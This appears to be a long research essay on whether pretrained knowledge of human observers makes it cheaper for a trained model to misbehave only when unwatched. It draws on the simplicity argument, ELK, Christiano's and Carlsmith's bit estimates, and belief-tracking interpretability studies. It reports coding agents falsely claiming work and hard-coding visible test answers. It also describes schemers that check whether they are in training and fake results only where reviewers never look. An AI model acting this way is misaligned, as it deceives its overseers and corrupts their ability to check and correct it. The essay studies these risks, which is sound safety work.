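# Pretrained Knowledge of Human Observers and the Cost of Misbehaving Only When Unobserved

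## The simplicity argument and the reply from pretrained knowledge

In AI safety research, the simplicity argument is the claim that training favours a model that always behaves as intended over one that misbehaves only when nobody will notice. Selective misbehaviour is said to need extra machinery, because the model has to predict what people will notice. A common reply is that language models already contain this machinery. They learn from a great deal of human writing, much of it about what people see, believe and check, so further training might only have to connect that knowledge to behaviour. How far this reply weakens the argument depends on how much information the connection requires and how much reward unnoticed misbehaviour gets in training.

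Suppose a coding assistant writes software and reports whether the software passes its tests. A reviewer reads the reports, reruns some of the tests, and gives a score that is used to train the assistant further. One possible assistant never fakes a test result, while another fakes results only where the reviewer will not look, such as on a slow test that the reviewer never reruns. The reviewer cannot tell the two apart, and may score the faking assistant higher because its reports contain more passes.

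A policy is a rule for what a model does in each situation. The assistant that never fakes follows the honest policy, so it behaves as intended whether or not anyone would notice misbehaviour. The other assistant follows a detection-sensitive policy, so it misbehaves only when it predicts that no observer will notice. An observer is a person or automated grader whose judgement of a model's output affects the model's training or use. A grader is any human or automated process that scores outputs.

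Real coding agents do things that resemble the faked test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files and then compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs, its report did not disclose this. The rate may be falling, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better agents score on tests they can see than on tests they cannot, and it documents agents that stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. None of this establishes a detection-sensitive policy, because an agent that skips files on every long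 job, watched or not, would leave the same record.

### How training chooses between policies that score alike

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, which teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. Fine-tuning is any later training that adjusts the pretrained weights, including reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a grader scores them. Both stages usually use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that improves the model's score.

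Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but behave differently on new data. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a network trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well in training, but networks consistently sort by colour in the test. Machine-learning researchers call this built-in tendency an inductive bias.

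There is fairly direct evidence that one such bias is towards simple solutions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of 128 inputs. The networks saw only 64 of the inputs, which 2<sup>64</sup> rules fit perfectly, so a learner that picked among those rules at random would do no better than chance on the other 64. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple. Changing the starting weights in a way that weakens the bias made performance on simple rules significantly worse. The probability of a randomly initialised network computing a given rule also dropped roughly exponentially as the rule got more complex. These were tiny networks that started from random weights, so expecting the same of a large model during fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

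"Simple" has several meanings in this debate. In the simplicity argument, it refers to description length, the number of bits it takes to specify a policy.

1. The honest policy and a detection-sensitive policy can earn the same score in training, so the score does not decide between them.
2. Among policies that score equally well, gradient descent tends to find one with a short description.
3. The honest policy needs a description of the intended behaviour and nothing more.
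4. The detection-sensitive policy needs that description too, because it must behave as intended wherever an observer looks. On top of it come the misbehaviour, a way to predict the observer, and a rule for choosing between the two behaviours.
5. The detection-sensitive policy therefore has the longer description, and training favours the honest one.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, makes a similar argument. It considers an AI that predicts events and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions about them. An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents into human terms. A bad reporter, the "human simulator", gives the answer a person would reach from the visible evidence, so it is wrong exactly when that person would be fooled. The bad reporter has to specify an entire model of a human, whereas the honest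 one only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. A penalty on complexity might therefore select the honest reporter.

The same report then gives a counterexample to step 3. The complexity of simulating a human depends only on how complicated the human is, but an honest reporter's complexity can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, for example, the reporter needs many rules to translate that into how many people are in the room. For a large enough predictor, the honest reporter could therefore be more complex than the human simulator. This is probably not much of a problem for faked test results, since people and coding models share the concept "the test ran and failed", but it might be for questions about things humans understand poorly.

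### Four parts, and what pretraining may have paid for

The reply from pretrained knowledge is an objection to step 4. A detection-sensitive policy has four parts, and a model may already have some of them when pretraining ends.

| Part | In the coding assistant | What pretraining may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Writing a convincing report of a test that never passed | Most of it, since a model that can write a real test log can write a false one |
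| Honest behaviour for observed cases | Running the test and reporting the outcome | Much of the skill; the honest policy needs this part as well, so its cost largely cancels |
| Observer model | Predicting which tests the reviewer will rerun | General knowledge of what reviewers see, believe and check, though perhaps not the habits of this reviewer |
| Switch | Faking or reporting according to that prediction | Unclear; stories about people who cheat when unwatched contain the pattern, but the assistant's own behaviour need not follow it |

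The observer model is whatever inside the network represents what an observer sees, believes and checks. For a network that starts from random weights, it is plausibly by far the largest part of the complexity needed to misbehave only when unobserved. However, predicting human text already rewards a network for modelling people. For this reason, Paul Christiano suggested in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) that an AI might reuse its machinery for predicting humans to game its training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, likewise counts only the complexity that a policy adds to a world model the network already has. If they are right, the network needs to add only the switch between behaving well and misbehaving, and whatever finds the relevant prediction inside the network and adapts it to the observer at hand.

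That remaining bill is the extra cost, written D:

$$D = L(\text{detection-sensitive} \mid \text{pretrained weights}) - L(\text{honest} \mid \text{pretrained weights})$$

L stands for description length, and the bar means "given", so L counts only what a policy adds to the pretrained weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it has access to those weights. If the score measures how closely the program's behaviour matches a policy, this length is the L in the formula.

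No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, but researchers can find some program that works, and its length is an upper limit on L. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs from compressed prompts, compressed training examples, or low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original network stays fixed. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent on grade-school mathematics problems. Without such programs, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. But another of them, SmolLM3, reached its best score on the same problems only with programs of around 50 billion bits. Knowing that pretraining has supplied an ability therefore tells us little about how long a program must be to use it. A few thousand bits can be enough for decent performance, but the best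 the model can do can require vastly more. A detection-sensitive policy that rarely gets caught may need an observer model working near its best.

Measuring a small adapter for each policy does not by itself yield D, because each adapter gives only an upper limit on a policy's length, and upper limits on two lengths do not limit their difference. But if a patch of k bits makes the shortest program for the honest policy detection-sensitive, then D is at most about k.

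D can also be negative. Hubinger compares models that pursue goals and assumes, as the reply does, that they all share one world model, so their description lengths differ only because of their goals. A model that shares its developers' goal must store that goal, which may be complicated, in its weights. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out, each time it runs, that behaving well in training serves that goal, so it never has to store the intended behaviour. On this analysis, simplicity favours the deceptive model, but speed counts against it because it has to do more reasoning to reach the same output. Hubinger's deceptive model is narrower than a detection-sensitive policy (an assistant can fake slow tests without any long-term goal), but the analysis shows that step 4 relies on an assumption about how the policy stores its good behaviour.

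### Trading simplicity against fit

The two policies will often score differently, contrary to the assumption in Step 1. Christiano's essay also points out that training data may contain predictable errors, in which case a policy that exploits them scores better than an honest one. In the coding example, the error is that the reviewer habitually gives credit for a test pass when nobody reruns the test.

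Bayes' rule puts simplicity and fit on one scale. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the probability of a policy halves with each extra bit of description. The odds of the detection-sensitive policy against the honest one then start at 2<sup>−D</sup>. Let g be the average number of bits per training example by which the detection-sensitive policy fits the reward better. Each example multiplies the odds by 2<sup>g</sup> on average, and after n examples

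$$\log_2(\text{odds}) = -D + n g$$

The policies break even when n = D/g. As an invented example, suppose that faking gains 10 bits on the one task in a thousand where the reviewer has a blind spot, and nothing elsewhere, so that g = 0.01. If D is 1,000,000 bits, the policies break even at 100 million examples. If pretraining has cut D to 1,000 bits, they break even at 100,000. In either case, just 1,000 more examples add 10 bits, which puts the odds at about a thousand to one in favour of the detection-sensitive policy.

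If g is zero, the formula reduces to −D, whatever the value of n. An observer model that adds little complexity then narrows the honest policy's advantage without reversing it, and even a D of 10 bits leaves the odds at about a thousand to one for honesty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* discusses this case explicitly. With error-free data, both reporters answer equally well, and training favours the one with the smaller penalty. Pretrained knowledge of observers therefore cannot make the detection-sensitive policy more likely than the honest one unless the reward also favours unnoticed misbehaviour or the honest policy is itself complex. If the assistant misjudges its reviewer and gets caught, and the penalties outweigh the gains, g is negative and more training favours honesty.

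The formula is an idealisation. Mingard and colleagues find an exponential decline with complexity, but its rate depends on the network, and the halving per bit is a convenient choice. Reward is also not a probability, so g needs a convention for converting reward into bits. The most serious problem is probably that the formula ignores the route training takes. Hubinger cites cases in which separate fine-tuning runs of one model on the same data produced very different behaviour on new data. If training is like that, it may settle on whichever policy starts to earn reward early, regardless of the policy's length. The formula is still useful for showing why the claims that D is low and that g is positive need separate evidence.

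### Three questions for every case

Different experiments on pretrained knowledge address different questions: whether a model has the knowledge, whether its behaviour uses that knowledge, and how much training had to add to connect the two. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Tests of belief tracking (representing what a person believes separately from what is true), probes (simple classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activations), and evidence of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from real use) all bear on whether a model has knowledge of human observers. A model could pass all of these tests and still behave identically in front of every observer. To find out whether behaviour uses the knowledge, an experimenter has to change the observer, or the model's beliefs about the observer, and see whether the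 behaviour changes. Reward-seeking counts as using the knowledge, because the model conditions its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Finding out how much it takes to connect the knowledge to behaviour requires measuring that connection directly, for instance as the size of an adapter or the number of training examples needed to create it.

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (November 2026), a small experiment, tests whether a model uses this knowledge in a case close to the opening example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the same task in three versions: plain, with a note that the code would become training data for a new model, and with that note plus a statement that no human would review the output. On a task of speeding up code for graphics processors, measures of effort rose 42 to 62 percent between the plain version and the last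 one, while the quality of the code fell 25 percent. In a larger rerun, the drop in quality was smaller and statistically inconclusive. On a bug-fixing task, turns per session rose from 4.8 to 5.7, and every run found the same fix. The wording changed how the agent worked, but mostly by making it take more steps, which is hardly what one would expect of an assistant that cuts corners when no human will review its work.

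## Counting the extra bits: Christiano's and Carlsmith's estimates

The odds formula is only as accurate as its value for D. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, roughly estimated parts of D in 2021, and Carlsmith did the same in *Simplicity arguments* in 2023. Both estimates are theoretical and use invented or deliberately generous figures. In Christiano's example, the policy that relies on a model of people takes fewer bits to specify than the honest one. In Carlsmith's, the difference between the two policies looks negligible or decisive depending on what "simple" means.

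### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano's example is an AI that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the training answers after watching what happened. The AI's world model represents how things are and how they will develop. The final part of the network, called the head, turns this representation into an answer.

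Two heads can fit the training answers. The honest head translates the question into the world model's terms, finds the answer there and puts it back into words. The human-answer head looks up what the people who write the training answers would say. The two disagree when those people are wrong. If someone is blackmailing Alice and hides it well, the world model may still represent the blackmail. The honest head then reports it, while the human-answer head reports that nothing is wrong.

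The human-answer head can reuse whatever the AI already has for predicting people. Christiano adds in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that the honest head may need new machinery to put the AI's own knowledge into words. This machinery is in effect a dictionary between the world model and natural language, and much of it can't be derived from a short rule.

To make the comparison concrete, Christiano supposed that the world model takes a trillion bits (N), the honest head 10,000 bits and the human-answer head 1,000. If the human-answer head stands in for the detection-sensitive policy, the world model cancels and

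$$D = (N + 1{,}000) - (N + 10{,}000) = -9{,}000$$

The reply from pretrained knowledge requires only that D be small. Here D is negative, which is a stronger claim. The model of people takes no extra bits because the world model already contains people, while the honest policy needs extra bits for a dictionary that its rival can do without. If each bit halves a policy's probability, the human-answer head starts out 2<sup>9,000</sup> times as likely as the honest head, even when the training answers contain no errors.

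These figures reflect one assumption, that a dictionary is longer than an instruction to look up what people would say. None of them comes from a real network, and most of the later argument is about whether the assumption holds.

### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano's remedy starts from a redundancy. A world model that predicts how people answer questions must already contain a good deal about what words mean, and the honest head stores the same information a second time. Christiano proposed to store it in the honest head first and let the model of people inherit it. Training would look for a network with both heads and fill it in over two stages:

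1. The first stage sets both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, but keeps only versions in which the two heads agree on every training question.

The agreement rule saves bits in the following way. Imagine drawing the missing half of the world model at random and discarding every draw in which the heads disagree. If one draw in 2<sup>k</sup> survives, each survivor becomes 2<sup>k</sup> times as probable as before, which is worth k bits. A human drawn at random would almost never use language correctly. Suppose the chance is one in 2<sup>10,000</sup>, the same as the chance of drawing a correct honest head. The rule then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

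$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000$$

Without the rule, the two-headed network would take N + 11,000 bits to specify, more than either head alone. The rule reduces this to exactly the number of bits needed for a network with only the human-answer head. The reduction depends on training questions varied enough to determine correct language use, and on people having answered them correctly. It shrinks if random world models produce competent speakers more often than random heads translate correctly. Christiano's extreme case is a world model that simulates physics from the big bang until language users evolve.

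This step can achieve at most a tie. To break it, Christiano added a more careful, AI-assisted labelling process that catches some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. A head that copies the ordinary labellers then fits the data badly. A head could copy the careful process instead, but Christiano estimated that this would take 2,000 bits, which gives the honest network a 1,000-bit advantage in length if several further assumptions hold. The remaining label errors still matter because, by the odds formula, any steady gain from copying them eventually outweighs a fixed advantage in length.

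In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021), Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, described a series of ways it could fail. Some concern how the bits are counted. For example, the sum above assumes that dividing the world model between two stages adds no complexity, which is true under only some mathematical descriptions of training's bias towards simplicity.

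A deeper difficulty is that dishonest networks can also save bits by imposing a rule on the world model. A network that only outputs what people would say could replace the agreement rule with another, such as "keep only world models that are logically consistent". An honest network could impose both rules. But if consistency already determines part of how language works, adding agreement saves fewer than 10,000 bits, too few to offset the bits needed to specify the honest head. Worse, the dishonest network's rule could require the world model to predict one part of every training input from the other part. That might determine nearly the whole world model, including language, and leave the agreement rule no bits to save.

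One repair is to check agreement on all possible inputs, so that the rule contains no information about the training data. People would get many of those inputs wrong, so the heads should have to agree only where the modelled human understands the question. The simplest way to satisfy this version is to model a human who understands nothing, because then the heads never have to agree. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the repair, much as the prediction rule is to the original version.

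These failures concern a training method that is still only theoretical. Ordinary fine-tuning has no agreement rule, so if honest reporting needs a 10,000-bit dictionary, nothing offsets those extra bits.

### Who pays for the model of the human

Later in 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* restated the problem more generally, with the human simulator as the bad reporter and a "direct translator" as the honest one. In its main example, a predictor forecasts what the cameras guarding a diamond will show, and the reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, only the direct translator reports the theft.

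These correspond closely to Christiano's two heads, but here the human simulator's description must include its own model of a person, which Christiano's earlier sum already counted as part of N. A preference for short descriptions therefore disfavours the human simulator in the diamond example, at least while the predictor is small, and favours its counterpart in the train example. The sign of D depends on whether the network has a usable model of the observer before it learns to answer questions.

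A language model is closer to the train example, since it comes out of pretraining with at least some model of people.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for ways to train a direct translator, and its *ELK prize results* sort most of the 197 entries by how they might fail. Several entries proposed recognising the human simulator by its contents. The simulator must contain something like a model of a person, so training could penalise any reporter that is easy to convert into a predictor of human behaviour. The counterexample is a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can convert it. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, a scrambled simulation is still simpler and faster. Other counterexamples rely on the same assumption, which the contest did not test on any network.

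A human simulator also differs from an assistant that misbehaves only when unobserved. It follows one rule everywhere, which is to give the answer the person would give. It can be short because it needs no switch between two kinds of behaviour and doesn't store the intended behaviour separately. It makes the observer's errors whether or not they help it. For example, a coding assistant of this kind would report a sound program as broken if the reviewer would wrongly think so, but a policy that misbehaves for gain would not. The rule also covers only answers, so an agent deciding whether to open a file or run a test has no human answer to repeat.

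In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger points out that a language model that has seen programmers make the same mistake many times will reproduce it, even if the model could in some sense write the correct code. Such a model is imitating its training text, which doesn't require predicting a reviewer, so it would make the mistake even if the most careful reviewer were checking its code.

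In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes a broader version of the human-answer head called the "instrumental policy", which gives whatever output it predicts training will score highest. This policy is closer to the faking assistant and covers actions as well as answers. Doing the work properly scores best when the reviewer reruns tests, but faking the result may score best when the reviewer never looks. Christiano distinguishes this from deceptive alignment (behaving well in training as a means to some other goal), since the policy may seek a good score for its own sake and have no plan to gain influence.

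The instrumental policy is a problem for step 4 of the simplicity argument because it produces both good and bad behaviour from a single rule and an observer model, without storing either behaviour separately. Its length depends on how many bits it takes to connect "what will score well" to the output, and Carlsmith's estimates can help us think about that connection.

### Carlsmith's pointers

Christiano's bits measure something like the length of a program. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity that are often conflated. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language, and it is unclear how much that matters here. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters, or weights, the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly works with parameter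 simplicity, partly because there is an understandable reason for training to favour it. If an algorithm uses fewer parameters, the network can use the rest to get more reward in other ways. Carlsmith also warns against defining the simpler policy as the one that is more probable to begin with, because then training would favour simplicity by definition.

The estimates concern schemers, meaning models that behave well in training so as to gain power later. They build on the decomposition in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which treats a model as three parts:

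$$L(\text{model}) \approx L(\text{world model}) + L(\text{optimiser}) + L(\text{goal})$$

The optimiser is the procedure that searches for ways to achieve the goal. Like the world model, it is much the same in all the models Hubinger compares, so only the last term differs. Hubinger considers an aligned model that stores the whole training objective, and also one that stores a pointer to it, such as "whatever these instructions ask for", and works out the rest.

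How much can a schemer save by having a simpler goal? Carlsmith starts with the cost of storing a concept such as honesty in full. Suppose that a network with a trillion parameters spends at most 1 percent of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

parameters. Strictly speaking, a million is an average, so honesty could take more than its share, but the inputs are conservative (an unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words). A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 of them, about a millionth of the network.

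The real saving should be far smaller, because the schemer could hardly pass for honest without having the concept of honesty too. The two models differ only in how many parameters they need to turn a concept into a goal once the world model contains it. Carlsmith imagines the concepts as entries in a database, and the goal as a pointer that gives the number of one entry. A 50-bit pointer can pick out any of 2<sup>50</sup> entries, about a quadrillion. At one parameter per bit, pointing to honesty takes at most about 50 parameters more than pointing to the simplest available goal, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Even this estimate is generous, since it allows the network about a thousand concepts per parameter. A database the size of an unabridged dictionary would need a pointer of only 19 bits.

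Some entries might take fewer bits to point to than others. In Carlsmith's illustration, "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection, is entry 125,355. These numbers take 4 and 17 bits in binary. A schemer's goal can be any entry with a low number, whereas an honest model has to use the entry for honesty, whatever its number. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument for schemers, but he doubts that real networks resemble databases.

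In these estimates, as in Christiano's, the honest model needs the extra bits. The difference between goals alone makes D no lower than about −50, compared with Christiano's −9,000. But a schemer may need additional parameters for reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop, which would raise D. Hubinger argues that this reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary values a network computes on each run, so it need not lengthen the description. Carlsmith is less sure, and the database picture cannot settle the question.

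Whether 50 bits is a small number depends on which kind of simplicity matters in training. If a simpler goal just frees 50 parameters for other work, the benefit is probably far too small to affect training. But if each extra bit halves a policy's probability, 50 extra bits make it about a quadrillion times less likely. Hubinger describes the same uncertainty by asking how many bits "underwater" honest models are. A gap of 10 bits might be fairly easy to close, whereas 10,000 bits might require redesigning the training process.

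Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt the strict halving rule. If training selected very strongly for the simplest goal, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect schemers that want to maximise hydrogen even when training had been entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible, and in most accounts of scheming the model's goal is related to what it was trained on. The path training takes probably matters a great deal, and if so, a difference of a few dozen bits may have very little effect on the outcome.

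The 50 bits cover only the address of a concept, not the machinery that reads the address and lets the concept steer behaviour. Carlsmith suspects that training can repurpose the parameters that already represent the concept, in which case the machinery would need few extra bits too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of several thousand bits for grade-school mathematics, which is a reminder, though from a different task, that labelling a concept does not by itself connect it to behaviour.

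### Whether honesty gets the same discount

If pretraining supplies a model of the observer, it may also supply most of what a model needs to report honestly. A coding assistant has to represent whether a test passed to fix the program. An honest report then requires a pointer to that representation, just as a human simulator requires a pointer to what the reviewer will conclude. This symmetry objection casts doubt on Christiano's 9,000-bit gap, because the honest head no longer has to encode its own dictionary.

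Carlsmith's cap of 50 bits per pointer gives a rough idea of how many extra bits remain. The calculations below apply the cap to policies Carlsmith did not consider, and they leave out the bits needed for the mechanism that makes a pointer work.

| Policy | What it adds to the pretrained weights | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A pointer to what happened | At most 50 bits |
| Human simulator | A pointer to what the reviewer would conclude | At most 50 bits |
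| Detection-sensitive, with a separate switch | A pointer to what happened, one to whether the reviewer will notice, one to the false report, and a switch of s bits | At most 150 + s bits |

For the human simulator, D is now between −50 and 50 bits. For the policy with a switch, D is at most 100 + s bits and cannot be negative, because that policy contains the honest policy's pointer. The switching policy keeps its disadvantage when both it and the honest policy reuse what pretraining has built, but the disadvantage may be tiny compared with the bits needed to learn an observer model from scratch. This roughly matches the reply from pretrained knowledge. The human simulator, however, loses the large advantage it had in Christiano's example.

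Hubinger raised the symmetry objection before examining Christiano's remedy. He judged the objection very plausible but gave two cases in which it fails. In one, the world model represents people as collections of neurons. It can predict what a person will say, but it represents the meanings of words too indirectly for an honest head to extract them. This seems unlikely for a language model, which has learned about people mostly through what they write.

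In Hubinger's other case, which is harder to dismiss, the world model contains a procedure for how people reason in words, including their usual mistakes. The easiest way for an honest head to reuse this procedure is to copy all of it, and the result behaves just like a human simulator. A language model may be in this position, because its most accessible notion of "true" could be closer to "what people generally accept as true". A pointer to that notion would look honest on every question the reviewer can judge correctly.

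A pointer therefore has to be not only short but also aimed at the right thing. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says a model that relies on a pointer is like a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but learning more about mothers later doesn't change what the duckling follows. Likewise, "what happened" and "what the reviewer will believe happened" give the same answer whenever the reviewer is right, so training on those examples cannot move the pointer from one to the other. The two labels may also be equally long.

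The discount may also be unequal in a simpler way. Pretraining rewards a language model for producing what a person would write next, so saying what people would say is close to its default behavior and may hardly need a pointer. Honest reporting has to override that default wherever people are wrong. For a failed software test, the override probably adds few bits, because the model and the reviewer have the same concept of failure and the evidence is in the test log. The symmetry objection is strong in that case, but much weaker when the model has worked out something that no person has put into words.

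### Running time

Description length doesn't measure how long a policy takes to run, and running time can favour a different policy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* points out that to answer even one question, a human simulator has to reason from the video to a belief as a person would. The direct translator may be able to look the answer up, because the predictor has already computed it. A penalty on computation could therefore favour honesty even where a preference for short descriptions does not, and the advantage might grow with the size of the predictor, since there would be more computation to reuse.

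The same report gives two reasons why this could fail. First, if the predictor tracks about 10<sup>13</sup> variables, looking up a single fact may require consulting many of them, while simulating a person who faces an easy question takes about the same time however large the predictor becomes. Second, it may be possible to know what a person will believe before knowing what is true. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to take it. The guard's future belief is then settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter that has to answer quickly saves time by reporting the belief.

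For misbehaviour with a switch, the comparison is more direct. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* sets out three designs for an AI that plans towards a goal:

- The honest design stores the intended objective, or something close to it, and pursues it.
- The fast deceptive design stores the intended objective and a hidden goal. On every input it checks whether it is still in training, for instance by looking for the solution to a factoring problem too hard for its developers to have solved.
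- The simple deceptive design stores only a simple goal, and works out afresh each time what the training process wants and why it should play along.

The fast deceptive design is the closest to an assistant that fakes only unwatched tests. It is slightly longer than the honest design, because it contains the check and the second goal, and slightly slower, because it runs the check, so it loses on both counts. The simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but considerably slower, so which one wins depends on how training weighs speed against length. The essay argues that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it by search. Its evidence is suggestive at best. In computer chess, matching a few years of human software improvements through longer search alone takes an exponential increase in computing power.

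Carlsmith tries to quantify this trade for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to conclude that it should behave well, the reasoning uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters, even on the million-parameter estimate. Carlsmith concludes that the extra time probably outweighs the saving in length, but that other influences, such as when developers happen to stop training, could make both negligible. There is no known way to convert between steps and parameters. The estimate also assumes that the reasoning delays the task, but a network might do both in parallel.

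A schemer could reach the conclusion "do well in training" once and store it rather than working it out each time, although the stored conclusion would take up parameters and so add to the description length. A prediction about whether misbehavior will be detected is harder to store, because the answer changes with the situation. For example, an assistant that fakes the results of slow tests has to predict whether the reviewer will rerun each one.

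But the model may already have made much of that prediction. Writing a useful report involves anticipating what its reader knows and will want to check, so a detection-sensitive policy may only need to use a result that the honest policy also computes. Speeding up code, by contrast, requires no thought about who will review it, so predicting the reviewer would be extra work. Even then, the extra work may not take extra time. An ordinary language model runs all of its layers for every token, so a calculation that fits into spare capacity is a disadvantage only if it displaces something useful. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, thinking about the reviewer can lengthen the reasoning, and a penalty on length could discourage such thinking.

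Developers could add such pressure on purpose. The essay on speed and simplicity suggests starting with a tight limit on thinking time and relaxing it only until the model does the task well. Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, is pessimistic about strong versions of this because larger networks tend to generalise better. In one experiment with translation models, a network just large enough to fit its training data did worse on new data than both smaller and larger ones. A mild preference for speed might avoid this drop in performance. It might also be enough to favour the honest design over the fast deceptive one, which is longer as well as slower.

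These comparisons all count the time spent thinking but not the time spent on the task. In the coding example, the honest assistant has to run the slow test, which might take an hour, while the faking assistant writes one false line. If training rewards finishing quickly, saving that hour matters far more than the few steps it takes to predict whether the reviewer will rerun the test. Carlsmith notes that deception also takes extra work, because a deceiver has to invent details and keep them consistent, whereas an honest person can recall what happened. Faking a single line that reads "passed" takes almost none of this work, but an assistant that fakes a week of experiments has to make up logs, timings and intermediate files, which may be more work than doing the experiments.

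## How language models track what a character saw and believes

Christiano's and Carlsmith's estimates both assume that a network's knowledge of people takes a form that a policy can use. Experiments on the internals of language models partly support this assumption, although the most detailed experiments use characters in very short stories.

Suppose that in a story, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The faking assistant in the coding example needs the same ability, because it has to represent both the reviewer's belief that the slow test passed and the fact that it failed, without mixing them up.

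Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, traced this ability to two parts of a model's internal state. One part, the slot, holds the colour. The other, the router, determines whether the model answers a question with the colour Anna believes is real or the actual colour.

### Beliefs that probes can read

Earlier work had found that activations carry information about what a character believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained probes on the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some probes predicted whether the statement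 was true, and others whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were more than 80 percent accurate.

To check whether the network uses this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered questions. Pushing towards "Noor believes this" had little effect. A direction that contrasts the two views, "Noor believes this and it is false", changed the answers considerably:

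| Model | Correct when the character missed the change | Correct when the character saw it | Correct in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

Random pushes changed these figures by at most three points. Mistral improved at the task overall. DeepSeek hardly improved on the strictest measure, so much of its gain probably came from favouring the false-belief answer in every story. The direction affects what both models say, but the experiment doesn't show how the network separates Noor's belief from the truth.

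### A slot for the colour

Steele and colleagues looked for that separation in models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. Most of their models had 7 or 14 billion parameters, because models with 3 billion did not track beliefs reliably. At each token, such a model holds a list of several thousand numbers, which its layers update in turn. The basic experiment swaps a small part of that list between two runs:

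1. In the first run, the story says that Anna believes the cup is blue, and the model answers "blue".
2. In the second run, the story says red.
3. The experimenters copy one slice of the internal state from the second run into the first, and leave everything else alone.
4. The first run now gives the answer "red".

The slice is a few directions, typically eight, in the list of numbers. A procedure called distributed alignment search finds the directions that best change the answer when swapped, without changing the model's weights. If copying the slice changes the answer from blue to red, the slice carries the colour.

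The search might find directions that can control the answer but play no part in how the model normally produces it. Steele and colleagues therefore tested each slice on stories the search had not used, and compared it with random slices of the same size. The random slices had almost no effect on the colour.

Models can also pass belief tests with shortcuts, such as repeating the last colour in the text or the only one. The stories therefore had their clauses in random order, and those about inferred or false beliefs always mentioned two colours. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94 percent when the story mentioned only one colour but 28 percent when it mentioned two, which is worse than guessing between them.

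### Stated and inferred beliefs

Some stories state a character's belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue." In others, the reader has to infer it. If Anna paints the cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting, Carol should think the cup is blue. Inferred beliefs are closer to the coding case, since an assistant usually has to work out what its reviewer believes from what the reviewer has seen.

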